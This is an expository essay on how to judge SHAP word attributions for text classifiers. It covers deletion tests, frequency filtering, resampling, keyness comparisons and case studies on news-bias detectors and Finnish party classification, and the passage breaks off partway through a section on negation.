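Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have no known true attributions to check the methods against, so they need some other reason to prefer one.

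Defenders of SHAP justify how it divides the classifier's output among words by the properties that division satisfies. Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity together, so anyone who wants a different division has to say which of the four to drop.

Simpler methods do not satisfy efficiency, the rule that the credits add up to the whole change in output. Leave-one-out credits each word with the fall in output when only that word is removed. In the invented example "truly great film", the falls are 0.38 for "great", 0.11 for "truly" and 0.05 for "film". They total 0.54, although the whole text raised the probability by only 0.45. Crediting each word with what it adds by itself gives a total of only 0.37. The Shapley values add up to exactly 0.45.

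Redundant words make the difference between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values larger. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective may leave the prediction unchanged. If a text has two such words and either one is enough to raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, each word has a leave-one-out score of zero and a Shapley value of 0.225.

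Efficiency also carries over from single texts to a corpus. Let m(w) be the number of times word w occurs and Mₖ(w) its mean SHAP value for class k. Then:

Σ_w m(w) × Mₖ(w) = Σ_texts ( outputₖ − base valueₖ )

If a classifier's outputs for 1,000 reviews exceed their base values by 300 in total, then multiplying each word's count by its mean SHAP value and adding the results also gives 300, provided the sum includes every word and punctuation mark. Mean absolute SHAP values don't add up this way, so the argument supports signed averages better than the unsigned bar charts that researchers usually print.

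Sarpong and Commey point out that a property of this kind is a theorem about the method, so it holds for any dataset and architecture. This is an advantage over benchmark evidence, but the theorem applies to exact Shapley values, not estimates. When PartitionExplainer leaves "great movie" unsplit, "movie" gets half the phrase's credit even if it contributed nothing, which violates the null-player property. Some critics also reject the properties as a guide to what a reader wants to know.

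### Measuring the model's own responses

A researcher can compute SHAP values just by submitting altered texts and recording the class scores. The procedure is the same for a BERT model on a laptop and a commercial service with secret weights. Delaunay (2026) argues in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that altering the input is the only practical way to get an explanation when a service returns nothing but probabilities.

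For this view, it matters more that the numbers come from the classifier and not from anyone's idea of a sensible reason. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that what a model relies on can differ from what people would consider a sensible reason. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced the questions with empty text. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. People asked to mark the important words would surely have marked the question, so an attribution method that agreed with them would have misdescribed this model.

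A method can alter the input and still fail to measure the classifier. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) examined input marginalization, which replaces a word with BERT's suggestions and averages the results. When the word to be replaced is "stepping" in a review containing "a good stepping stone", BERT suggests "stepping" with a probability of 0.979. The replacement is nearly always the original word, so the word's attribution is close to zero however the classifier uses it. The attribution stayed close to zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. SHAP avoids this fault because it hides a word behind a placeholder, but researchers had to test separately, in 2021, how far its values depend on what a model has learned.

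### How deletion tests work

If a ranking is right about which words matter, deleting the top words should change the output a lot. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two widely used scores in 2020:

comprehensiveness = average over k of ( p(full text) − p(text without its top k words) )

sufficiency = average over k of ( p(full text) − p(top k words alone) )

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the top words alone nearly reproduce the original probability. Researchers usually use several values of k, each a percentage of the text's length.

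A deletion curve plots the classifier's probability as words are removed one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, which leaves a small area under it. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the top words first, so a larger area is better.

SHAP ranks the words in "truly great film" in the order "great", "truly", "film". The table compares this order with its reverse. Each of the first two scores is an average of the results for one word and for two words.

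| | SHAP order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after deleting one, two and three words | 0.57, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.405 | 0.100 |
| Sufficiency | 0.100 | 0.405 |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.605 | 0.808 |

All these scores depend only on how the words are ranked, as Zhou and Shah prove for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Multiplying every SHAP value by ten would not change them. A good score is evidence for the ranking within a text, but it can't confirm the sizes of the SHAP values. It also provides little direct evidence about a mean over a corpus, which depends on those sizes.

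### What the deletion tests found

In the 2026 audit, Delaunay compared five ways of ordering words on Tev1-0.8B, which derives from the generative language model Qwen3.5 and is not a BERT classifier. It returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. The audit used two tasks. One, e-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is to judge how urgently a patient in an invented emergency-room note needs care.

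Four of the five orderings came from leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP, and the fifth was random. LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs for random partial texts, much as KernelSHAP does, but weights those texts by their similarity to the full text. S1-SHAP is Delaunay's name for KernelSHAP on the logit scale. The scores below are for the three-option questions in an experiment with 100 inputs across the two tasks. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

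| Method | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. | e-SNLI: deletion area | Triage: compr. | Triage: suff. | Triage: deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 0.059 | 0.197 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.464 | −0.022 | 0.152 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.453 | −0.065 | 0.122 |
| S1-SHAP | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.446 | −0.053 | 0.130 |
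| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.056 | 0.393 | 0.561 |

Both versions of SHAP did far better than chance. Sufficiency was negative on the triage notes, which means the model was more confident when given only the top words than when given the whole note, presumably because the notes contain filler.

SHAP's lead over other attribution methods is much smaller. LIME is within 0.02 of both SHAP versions on comprehensiveness and has the best score on triage. Delaunay writes that LIME and the SHAP versions consistently beat leave-one-out on sufficiency, but on e-SNLI leave-one-out scores 0.277, better than LIME and S1-SHAP. The audit is good evidence that SHAP finds words that change the output, but weak evidence that Shapley values are needed to find them.

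Zhou and Shah found similar results with a model much closer to BERT, a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences. Comprehensiveness was 0.612 for SHAP, 0.682 for LIME, 0.509 for leave-one-out and 0.218 for a random order.

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026), Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on IMDb film reviews and again on tweets labelled for hate speech. They ranked tokens by SHAP and by attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens. They took the attention weights from the last layer and averaged them over its attention heads. They then masked the top one, three or five tokens in 200 test texts per dataset and measured the average size of the change in the model's confidence, whether it rose or fell.

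| Model | IMDb: SHAP | IMDb: attention | Hate speech: SHAP | Hate speech: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7% | 28.4% | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa | 47.1% | 31.7% | 37.4% | 23.5% |
| DistilBERT | 38.5% | 26.1% | 30.2% | 19.7% |
| DeBERTa | 49.3% | 33.2% | 39.8% | 25.1% |

These are the figures for five tokens. The changes for SHAP were larger than those for attention in all 24 comparisons, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.8. Firmawan and Darnoto suggest that the changes are smaller for tweets because hateful meaning is often spread over slang and context.

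The consistency is impressive, but attention is a fairly weak baseline, since nobody designed it to measure a word's effect on the output. The study also doesn't include a random order for comparison.

### Do the tests favour methods that work by deletion?

Ju and colleagues object that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. Deleting a single word and recording the change in output is the leave-one-out method. They argue that the test therefore measures how similar two attribution methods are, and that a method can score well by removing words in the same way as the test.

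They showed this on a BERT sentiment classifier with three methods: leave-one-out, input marginalization (Marg), and HEDGE, which replaces words with BERT's padding token. The scores are average changes in probability, and higher is better.

| How the test altered the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaced the important words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
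| Padded over the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that matched it. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern for leave-one-out and input marginalization on two datasets. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that for generative models, too, such scores may unfairly penalise methods that lose information in different ways.

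Neither of the two BERT studies tested SHAP, but the objection applies to it. Firmawan and Darnoto removed tokens by masking them, as the SHAP software does when it computes its values. Attention involves no masking, so part of SHAP's lead may come from this shared method.

Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that a match between method and test can explain one method's narrow lead over another, but hardly a threefold lead over a random order. Delaunay ran the e-SNLI test twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with a mask placeholder. With the placeholder, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 and the random order's rose from 0.195 to 0.297, so the lead shrank from over three times to about two. The higher random score suggests that the placeholder itself disturbs the model, which would be unsurprising, since generative models of this kind don't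 train on masks as BERT does.

Defenders can also cite a 2022 comparison by Chan and colleagues. According to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), they tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency against four other measures and found that these two favoured more faithful explanations.

One way to avoid feeding a classifier damaged texts is to delete the top-ranked words from the training texts, train again and measure how far accuracy falls. When Pham and colleagues did this, most differences between leave-one-out and input marginalization were no longer statistically significant. But the new classifier's accuracy shows how much information the deleted words carried in the data, and the original classifier may have used other words.

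Tests with planted words answer the objection better, because the researcher knows in advance which words matter. Zhou and Shah gave film-review sentences random labels and added one word to each, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other. A classifier trained on these texts could do well only by using the added word. SHAP ranked that word first in 98% of cases, and in all cases when only one class had an added word.

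SHAP did less well when the planted text was more complicated. When Zhou and Shah added a whole sentence, such as "A total waste of time", SHAP's top places contained 61% of the planted words, or 75% when only one class had additions. With random rankings, the figure was about 25%. Some of SHAP's shortfall may be harmless, since a classifier can recognise that sentence without using "of".

Delaunay instead planted rules by instructing the models to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The audit counted only cases where the models followed the rule. When either of two code words was enough to trigger the rule, both SHAP versions ranked both words highest in all 28 cases, while leave-one-out found 71% of the code words and LIME found 89%. When any of three words was enough, SHAP again found all of them, while leave-one-out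 found 64% and LIME found 57%.

The argument from the properties predicts an advantage for these redundant words, so the two lines of support agree here. The advantage did not extend to the ordinary triage notes, where 55% of leave-one-out's top words came from the sentences with the planted medical signs, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random order.

### Two detectors of biased news

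Ghosh used SHAP largely in line with this view, to find out why two classifiers make different mistakes. Both classifiers, bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa, are transformers fine-tuned on BABE, a set of news sentences that experts labelled as biased or not. DA-RoBERTa is a RoBERTa model with extra pretraining for this kind of text.

Ghosh's sample for DA-RoBERTa had only 12 wrongly flagged sentences, against 37 for bias-detector. Neither sample included biased sentences that the model missed, so the analysis can't show which words led to those errors. Before averaging, Ghosh added up the values of each word's tokens and repaired strings that had run together (turning "dmnboasted" into "boasted").

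The top words for bias-detector by mean absolute SHAP value include "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". Those for DA-RoBERTa include "heartlessness", "flippantly", "lashed", "antisemitic" and "dubious". Both lists are full of loaded language, as one would hope. But some of the words are rare, and "heartlessness" may appear only once in a sample of 212 sentences.

Ghosh reports that DA-RoBERTa produced 63% fewer false positives than bias-detector. This figure compares false positives as a share of each sample, 15.6% and 5.7%. The count fell by 68%, from 37 to 12. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit a test set of 1,000 sentences, 559 of them biased. These figures imply that bias-detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of the unbiased sentences and DA-RoBERTa 2.7%, but that DA-RoBERTa missed more biased sentences, 165 compared with 111. Ghosh's significance test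 (p = 0.0167) compares total errors, and bias-detector made fewer of these, 148 compared with 177.

In bias-detector, attributions were stronger in wrongly flagged sentences (mean absolute SHAP value 0.0354) than in correctly flagged ones. DA-RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector responds to strong but misleading cues, such as an emotional tone in neutral reporting.

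This may be so, but 37 sentences is a small sample, and an average of absolute values can rise for other reasons. Suppose the two words in one sentence get 0.3 and 0.1, and the two in another get 0.5 and −0.1. Both pairs raise the output by 0.4, but the absolute mean is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Bias-detector's false alarms contain words with sizeable negative values, including "said" and "tuesday", so the higher average may partly reflect words that counted against the verdict.

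A large SHAP value doesn't show that a prediction is correct, since SHAP values are computed without the true label. Bias-detector gave its false alarms an average probability of 0.796, and the SHAP values have to account for those probabilities just as they would for correct predictions. A defender can reasonably count this in SHAP's favour. If a classifier confidently flags a neutral sentence because of one loaded word, a faithful explanation should give that word a large value.

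### What the view claims

The claim is that, for one classifier and one set of texts, hiding a high-ranked word the way the software does changed the model's output by a certain amount, on average over the partial versions of those texts. Sarpong and Commey insist that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, and want researchers to report what they counted as a missing word and what starting point they measured from.

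Two classifiers trained on the same data may rely on different words, as Ghosh's two detectors did. A defender of the ranking doesn't have to claim that its words are good evidence for the label, or that the classifier uses them for sensible reasons. On this view, the positive values for "alcohol" in the study of student talk correctly describe the model on those transcripts but imply nothing about students working on a different problem.

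## The view that the ranking is a list of leads to be tested

In their study of student talk, Wong and colleagues traced the surprising word "alcohol" back to the dialogue and counted some of the other listed words in the students' task texts. On a more cautious view, every listed word needs this treatment before anyone draws a conclusion from it. A high rank is a reason to suspect that the classifier uses a word in some consistent way. The researcher then tests that suspicion with a corpus check, counting who uses the word, how often and in which class, and reading the texts where it occurs.

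People who take this view can agree that SHAP fairly measures the classifier's responses in each text, but they worry about generalising from those texts to a statement such as "the model treats this word as a sign of the Centre Party". Some words rank near the top by chance. Others have a real, repeatable effect, but for a reason that no ranking shows, such as one member of parliament who speaks often and repeats a favourite phrase.

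### Why rare words crowd the top

A word's mean SHAP value is unreliable when it comes from only a few occurrences, because of sampling error. If the word's SHAP values have a standard deviation of σ, their mean over m independent occurrences has a standard error of σ / √m.

Suppose that 500 words each occur once and that their SHAP values follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. About 4.6% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so about 23 of the words will score above 0.6 or below -0.6, although none of them has any effect on average. Those 23 words could fill a top-20 list. If a word with the same distribution occurs 25 times, its average has a standard error of 0.06, so that average would have to fall more than ten standard errors from zero to pass the same threshold.

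| Occurrences of each of the 500 words | Standard error | Expected number beyond 0.3 | Expected number beyond 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 159 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 79 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 13 | under 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.8 | under 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.060 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A common word that really does move the output by 0.3 on average would rank behind about 159 words that occurred once and have no average effect, since that many are expected to score beyond 0.3. Real rankings contain many words that occurred once, because roughly half of the distinct words in most collections of text do.

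Using absolute SHAP values doesn't help. Under the same assumptions, the mean for a frequent word settles near 0.24, while the values for words that occur once still range from zero to above 0.6.

The calculation is too optimistic about repeated words, because it treats their occurrences as independent. Occurrences in one text share a topic and a writer. If any two SHAP values for a word in the same text have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes:

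σ × √( (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m )

With ρ = 0.5, a word that occurs 25 times in a single text has a standard error of 0.216, slightly larger than it would have with two independent occurrences.

### Filters and what they cost

The usual remedy is to rank only words that occur a minimum number of times. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, set the minimum at five so that each average would cover enough occurrences to be stable. They fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment datasets (two of film reviews, one of tweets and one of restaurant reviews) and ranked words by four attribution methods, none of which was SHAP. The scores had no sign, so a top word could favour either positive or negative sentiment.

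Many of the surviving words are ones we would hope to see, such as "mess" and "disturbing" for film reviews and "sad" and "excellent" for tweets. But "tooth" ranked first for restaurant reviews under both gradient methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. "Jurassic" ranked third for tweets under layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The method that traces attention weights ranked "undertaker" second and "fleetwood" fourth. These last two rankings may reflect a poor method more than a quirk of BERT, since deleting that method's top words reduced accuracy only slightly more than deleting random words.

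"Tooth" is harder to dismiss. It may come from reviewers who mention a sweet tooth, or from stray reviews of dentists in the data. A threshold of five occurrences can't distinguish these explanations, but reading the reviews that contain the word could, and would probably take a few minutes.

The threshold also removes rare words that matter. A hate-speech classifier may respond strongly, and correctly, to a slur that occurs twice in the test set. Rare words can also matter as a group. If a corpus contains forty different insults once each, the filter deletes all forty, even if the classifier responds mainly to insults. Grouping related words before filtering would keep them in the ranking, but the analyst would have to decide which words belong together.

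Requiring each word to appear in a minimum number of texts filters out words that are frequent only because one text repeats them. This is stricter than requiring a minimum number of occurrences, and in a small collection of short texts it may leave little besides function words like "the" and "of". Requiring a minimum number of speakers or writers is stricter still and also filters out words that reflect one person's habits, but it needs a record of who produced each text, which many datasets lack.

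A less obvious drawback of the speaker filter is that it can hide a serious flaw, a model that recognises individuals. Removing one member's favourite adverbs helps a reader who wants to know how members of a party talk, but a reader who wants to know what the classifier relies on needs to see them. For the second reader, printing the number of speakers beside each word is better than deleting the word.

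Resampling the corpus gives an interval for each word's mean attribution. The researcher draws N texts at random with replacement from a corpus of N, recomputes every word's mean, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of a word's resampled means form its interval. Drawing whole texts preserves the dependence between occurrences in the same text. If a few people produced much of the corpus, the researcher can resample by speaker instead.

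Resampling gives misleading intervals for rare words. If a word occurs once, each new sample either repeats its single value or lacks the word, so the interval has no width and the least reliable mean on the list looks perfectly precise. The intervals therefore need to be combined with a minimum count for each word. They also need some allowance for the length of the list, since among 5,000 words with no average effect, about 250 would have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The intervals also don't cover how the attributions would change if the model were retrained with another seed.

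### Keeping the words that survive a hundred retrainings

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, made retraining part of the filter. They used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and scored words with integrated gradients, not SHAP. Integrated gradients changes a text's token vectors in small steps from a blank placeholder to their real values and adds up how strongly the output responds at each step. The data were 38,760 English web texts in eight genres, including "how-to", "narrative" and "informational description".

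The procedure has six steps:

1. Shuffle the texts and split them at random, two-thirds for training and one-third for validation, with the same mix of classes in each part.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model with a newly randomised classification layer.
3. Classify the validation texts, accepting a class if its probability passes 0.7, and compute attributions only for true positives, the texts that really belong to the predicted class.
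4. Rescale the token scores within each text, give each word the highest score among its pieces, and keep the 20 top-scoring words per text.
5. Average each word's scores for each class.
6. Repeat everything 100 times. Keep a word only if its selection frequency, the share of runs in which step 4 selected it, is above 70%. Drop words found in fewer than five texts and strings without any letters.

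The filter changed the lists almost completely. Before filtering, the top ten words for "informational description" were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating", with scores between 0.79 and 0.93. Nine of them were selected in only one run each, and "colin" in three. The first word to pass the filter was "abstract", which was selected in 98 runs but had ranked 45th, with a score of 0.56. To collect 100 stable words per class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

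They interpret this as a sign of how unstable the attributions are. Rarity explains some of it. A word that occurs in only one text can be in the validation set in only about a third of the runs, so it can never pass a 70% threshold. A word in three texts has at least one of them in the validation set about 70% of the time. The selection-frequency rule therefore partly filters out rare words. But rarity can't explain why "lollies" made the list only once, because even a word from a single text would have been in the validation set about 33 times.

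The filter can also leave a class with no words, which an ordinary top-20 list never does. No word passed for the "spoken" genre, where the classifier's average F1 was only 26%.

Restricting the analysis to true positives and top-20 words leaves out words that count against a class. It also leaves out words that lead the classifier into errors, unless someone repeats the procedure on the false positives, as the researchers suggest. If the averages cover only the texts in which a word made the top 20, as the description implies, they overstate how much the word matters in other texts.

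The final lists of stable words include some strange ones, such as "lyricsmode" for song lyrics and "wordpress" and "flickr" for narratives, which are all names of websites. The classifier evidently uses these names consistently, but they reflect where the texts came from more than their genres. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021), used a threshold of 60%, which kept "lollies" (66 of 100 runs) and "1867" (92 runs) as words for narratives. The later, stricter threshold would remove "lollies", but only the rule about letters would remove "1867".

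### Comparing the selected words with the rest of the corpus

Rare words can also be studied in groups, by testing whether words with high SHAP values differ in kind from the words around them. Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, fine-tuned a German BERT model to sort newspaper texts into eight topics, such as politics, crime and sport. The corpus came with grammatical labels for every word. They ran KernelSHAP using TransSHAP and kept the top 10% of tokens with positive SHAP values in correctly classified texts.

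For each topic and each grammatical category, they compared two proportions:

k / n and K / N

Here k of the n selected tokens belong to the category, and so do K of the N tokens in all the texts on that topic. The second proportion is essential because ordinary nouns could make up most of the selected tokens simply by being common in newspapers.

Names of people, places and organisations were over-represented among the selected tokens in seven of the eight topics, all except "environment". Numbers were over-represented in politics, conflicts abroad, the economy and crime. The study sorts words into 11 categories, which makes 88 comparisons across the topics, so about four should fall outside a 95% interval by chance. Seven of the eight comparisons for names did, which is well beyond what chance would explain. A frequency filter would have deleted many of the individual names, and much of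 the evidence that the classifier relies on names.

Beyer and Frassinelli then looked at pairs of selected tokens in which one depends grammatically on the other, as an adjective depends on its noun. If the 46,043 selected tokens were a random draw from the 1,523,384 in the corpus, each would have a 3.0% chance of having its governing word in the selection too. The expected number of linked pairs is:

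46,043 × 46,043 / 1,523,384 ≈ 1,392

They found 5,360, nearly four times as many, and infer that the model gives disproportionate importance to words that are grammatically connected.

A random draw is an easy baseline to beat, however. The selected tokens all come from correctly classified texts, which make up about 71% of the corpus, based on the published accuracies. This alone raises the expected number of pairs to roughly 1,950. Governing words are also mostly nouns and verbs, and hardly ever articles. SHAP selected many names, and the parts of a full name are grammatically linked, so some of the excess pairs may just be first names with their surnames. A fairer comparison would draw random tokens from the same texts, with the same mix of word types. An excess would probably remain, but it might be much smaller.

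### One member's phrase and another member's adverbs

*Do all politicians sound the same?* (Tarkka, Elo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a corpus check can add to SHAP values for a BERT classifier, and where such a check can go wrong. Tarkka, Elo and colleagues fine-tuned FinBERT, a BERT model pretrained on Finnish, on 252,389 speeches given by 605 speakers in the Finnish parliament between 2000 and 2021. The model's task was to predict which of eight parties a speaker belonged to. They replaced party names with a placeholder because the names would reveal the answer.

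The model's average F1 across the parties was 0.66. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that learns one fixed weight per word, reached 0.58. The Swedish People's Party was easiest to recognise, with an F1 of 0.79, mainly because its members often speak Swedish.

For each party, the researchers drew 20 speeches at random from those the model had classified correctly with a probability above 90%. They computed SHAP values with PartitionExplainer and read the strongest phrases in context instead of relying on averages. Many of these phrases concerned the parties' well-known topics, such as peat and forestry for the Centre Party, abortion law for the Christian Democrats and government debt for the Finns Party. Others concerned style, and the researchers call these rhetorical cues.

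Some of the rhetorical cues made no obvious sense. One strong cue for the Centre Party was "sen tähden minusta tässä", roughly "because of that I think here". The researchers searched the training speeches and found the exact phrase once, spoken by a Christian Democrat. Its first two words, "sen tähden" ("because of that"), appeared 1,190 times in 991 speeches. Timo Kalli, a Centre Party member, accounted for 213 of these uses, or 18%. They conclude that the model learned to associate Kalli's habitual phrase with the party.

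The explanation is plausible, since an average speaker would account for only about two of the uses. But the study doesn't report how many of the other 977 came from Kalli's party colleagues, which matters more for a model that predicts parties. The Centre Party gave about a fifth of all speeches. If the other uses were spread in proportion to speeches, the party would account for about a third of all uses, including Kalli's, and "sen tähden" would be a moderate sign of the Centre.

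Searching until something fits also risks finding a coincidence. The full phrase pointed to the wrong party, so the researchers shortened it, and with 605 speakers, many ordinary phrases must have a speaker who uses them heavily. The researchers could have checked for this by running the same search on phrases of similar frequency that SHAP had not highlighted. If a single member of the predicted party rarely dominated the use of those phrases, the explanation for "sen tähden" would be much more convincing.

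The evidence about the Green Party is stronger. Adverbs such as "erikoisesti" ("peculiarly") and "täsmälleen" ("precisely") often had high SHAP values for the party, and 16 of the 20 sampled speeches were by one member, Erkki Pulliainen. He gave 4,525 of the party's more than 20,000 speeches, so a random sample of 20 would have included four or five of his.

The sample contained so many more because the researchers drew it from confident, correct predictions, and the model was evidently most confident about Pulliainen. Rönnqvist and colleagues also used only correct predictions, as did Beyer and Frassinelli. This keeps out the noise from misclassified texts, but it can fill a sample with whatever the model classifies most easily, in this case a single person.

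The model doesn't recognise every frequent speaker. The correlation between a speaker's number of speeches and the model's accuracy on them was 0.35. The model classified only 21% of Peter Östman's speeches correctly, although he had 896 in the dataset. However, the researchers split the data by speech rather than by speaker, so most speakers presumably appear in both the training and test sets. A test on speakers absent from the training data would show how much of the model's accuracy depends on recognising individuals.

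Reading the speeches also revealed a leak. The Finns and the Christian Democrats are the only parties with plural names, so when the placeholder was the subject of a plural verb, the model could use the verb ending to narrow the hidden name to those two. A ranking of single words would probably not have revealed this, because the cue is a combination of the placeholder and the verb ending.

Counting did not explain every cue. Nearly all speeches begin by greeting the chair with "Arvoisa puhemies" ("Honoured chairman"), yet all or part of this greeting was a cue for every party at least once. In one Green speech, "Arvoisa" was the strongest single cue. Some variants make sense as cues: the Finns use "Kunnioitettu puhemies" ("Esteemed chairman") more than other parties, and a "Mr" or "Mrs" in the greeting hints at the date of the speech. The researchers have no explanation for the standard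 version. A greeting that all parties use can't indicate a party by itself, but it may change the output in combination with other words in a particular speech.

### When people find other cues

Tarkka and colleagues also asked 438 people to identify the parties. Each person read five speeches from a set of 100 outside the model's training data, chose a party for each and marked the phrases that influenced the choice. People were right 30% of the time, compared with 62% for the model on the same speeches. Random guessing among eight parties would be right 12.5% of the time.

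People mostly marked topics. The model correctly classified one speech by a Social Democrat, relying partly on a mundane phrase that none of the 28 respondents marked. Nearly all of them marked a comment about where the European Union and the euro were headed, but only seven chose the correct party and twelve chose the Finns Party. In another speech, most people recognised the National Coalition by its talk of economic growth. The model also responded to that talk, but an accusatory question at the end led it to predict the Left Alliance instead.

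The gap in accuracy is a reason not to discard a top word just because it looks odd, since cues that people ignore can evidently help to identify a party. But people and model weren't compared on equal terms as readers of political language, because the model had trained on thousands of speeches, many presumably by the same members, while the respondents had only the text and whatever they knew about politics. An odd cue may help only because it identifies the speaker. Tarkka and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP showed them which features mattered but not why, and say that they would ideally have "an explanation for the explanation".

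### Keyness, or ranking words from counts alone

Linguists have long ranked the typical words of a collection of texts without using a classifier. A keyness statistic measures whether a word is unusually frequent in a target corpus compared with a reference corpus. For a text classifier, the target could be all the texts in one class and the reference all the others. Kyröläinen and Laippala (2023), in *Predictive keywords*, describe the common log-likelihood version. If a word occurs O₁ times among the N₁ words of the target and O₂ times among the N₂ words of the reference, then:

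E₁ = N₁ × (O₁ + O₂) / (N₁ + N₂), and likewise for E₂

LL = 2 × ( O₁ × ln(O₁ / E₁) + O₂ × ln(O₂ / E₂) )

E₁ and E₂ are the expected counts if the word were equally common in both. A score above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and one above 6.63 at the 1% level.

In an invented example, two classes have 1,000 texts and the same number of words each. A word occurs 40 times in the first class, in only five texts, and 10 times in the second, in nine texts. Counting occurrences gives an expected count of 25 in each class and a score of 19.3, so the word looks highly typical of the first class. Text dispersion keyness, which Egbert and Biber proposed in 2019, uses the same formula but counts texts instead. The counts are then 5 and 9, the expected count is 7, and the score falls to 1.2. By this measure the word isn't typical of either class, and if anything it leans toward the second.

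Even a simple classifier produces a different list from keyness. Kyröläinen and Laippala trained a linear SVM to separate 1,000 news articles from 1,000 personal blogs and compared its 100 highest-weighted words for blogs with the top 100 by text dispersion keyness. The lists shared 55% of their words. The SVM's list had more function words, and its highest-ranked words included "I", which ranked only 1,668th by text dispersion. Most articles probably quote somebody who says "I", so counting the texts that contain the word does not show how much more often bloggers use it.

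Word scores from fine-tuned BERT models also overlap with count-based scores without merely reproducing them, although this evidence comes from attention weights and other word scores rather than SHAP. *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT* (2021) reports that fine-tuned models attended to up to 64% of the terms chosen by the simplest count-based method. *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* (2021) compared BERT's word-importance scores with people's judgements of which words convey a style such as joy or politeness. BERT's scores matched those judgements better than a baseline computed from co-occurrence counts did, but the match was still weak, with a correlation of 0.288 for joy, one of the easier styles.

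This makes a disagreement between a SHAP ranking and a keyness ranking informative, although it can have several causes.

| SHAP ranking | Keyness | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for a class | Not typical of any class | Chance, if the word is rare; a meaning learned in pretraining; an effect that depends on the phrase | The number of occurrences, then the phrases around them |
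| Low for a class | Typical of that class | Other words carry the same information; the model doesn't use the word | Which words usually accompany it |
| High for a class | Typical of a different class | Negation or irony; an unusual speaker; credit shared with neighbours in an unsplit group | Every occurrence, in context |

Pretraining distinguishes BERT from methods that only count words. A classifier fine-tuned on film reviews may respond to "sublime" as praise even if the word never occurred in the training reviews, since the pretrained model already represents it as similar to "excellent". A keyness analysis of those reviews would not include the word, but a high SHAP attribution for it could still be correct.

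Agreement between the two rankings doesn't prove that a word is typical of a party either. Pulliainen's adverbs would probably score well as keywords of the Green Party, even by text dispersion, because they appear in so many speeches. Only a count of the speakers who use them would show that they reflect one speaker's habits.

The keyness results also depend on which texts and labels go into the calculation. Counts from the training texts, grouped by their true labels, show what the classifier could have learned. Counts from the test texts, grouped by the classifier's predictions, show which words are associated with its decisions. If "peculiarly" were typical of the speeches that the model assigns to the Greens, but not of speeches by Greens other than Pulliainen, the next step would be to read the speeches from other parties that the model had misclassified as Green.

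## The view that SHAP values answer a different question from the reader's

People who hold the first two views accept a word's SHAP value in a single text but disagree about how useful an average over many texts is. Sceptics object to the single value itself. A reader who sees "bad" highlighted in a film review usually wants to know how the word affects the classifier's output for that review. SHAP averages the word's effect over a huge number of versions of the review with words missing, most of which nobody would write.

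The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight. In a 100-token review, the version that shows all 99 other tokens therefore gets only 1% of the weight in a token's SHAP value, while versions that show fewer than 50 of them get half.

### "Not bad"

An invented two-word example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier gives the following scores, where a positive number means a favourable review.

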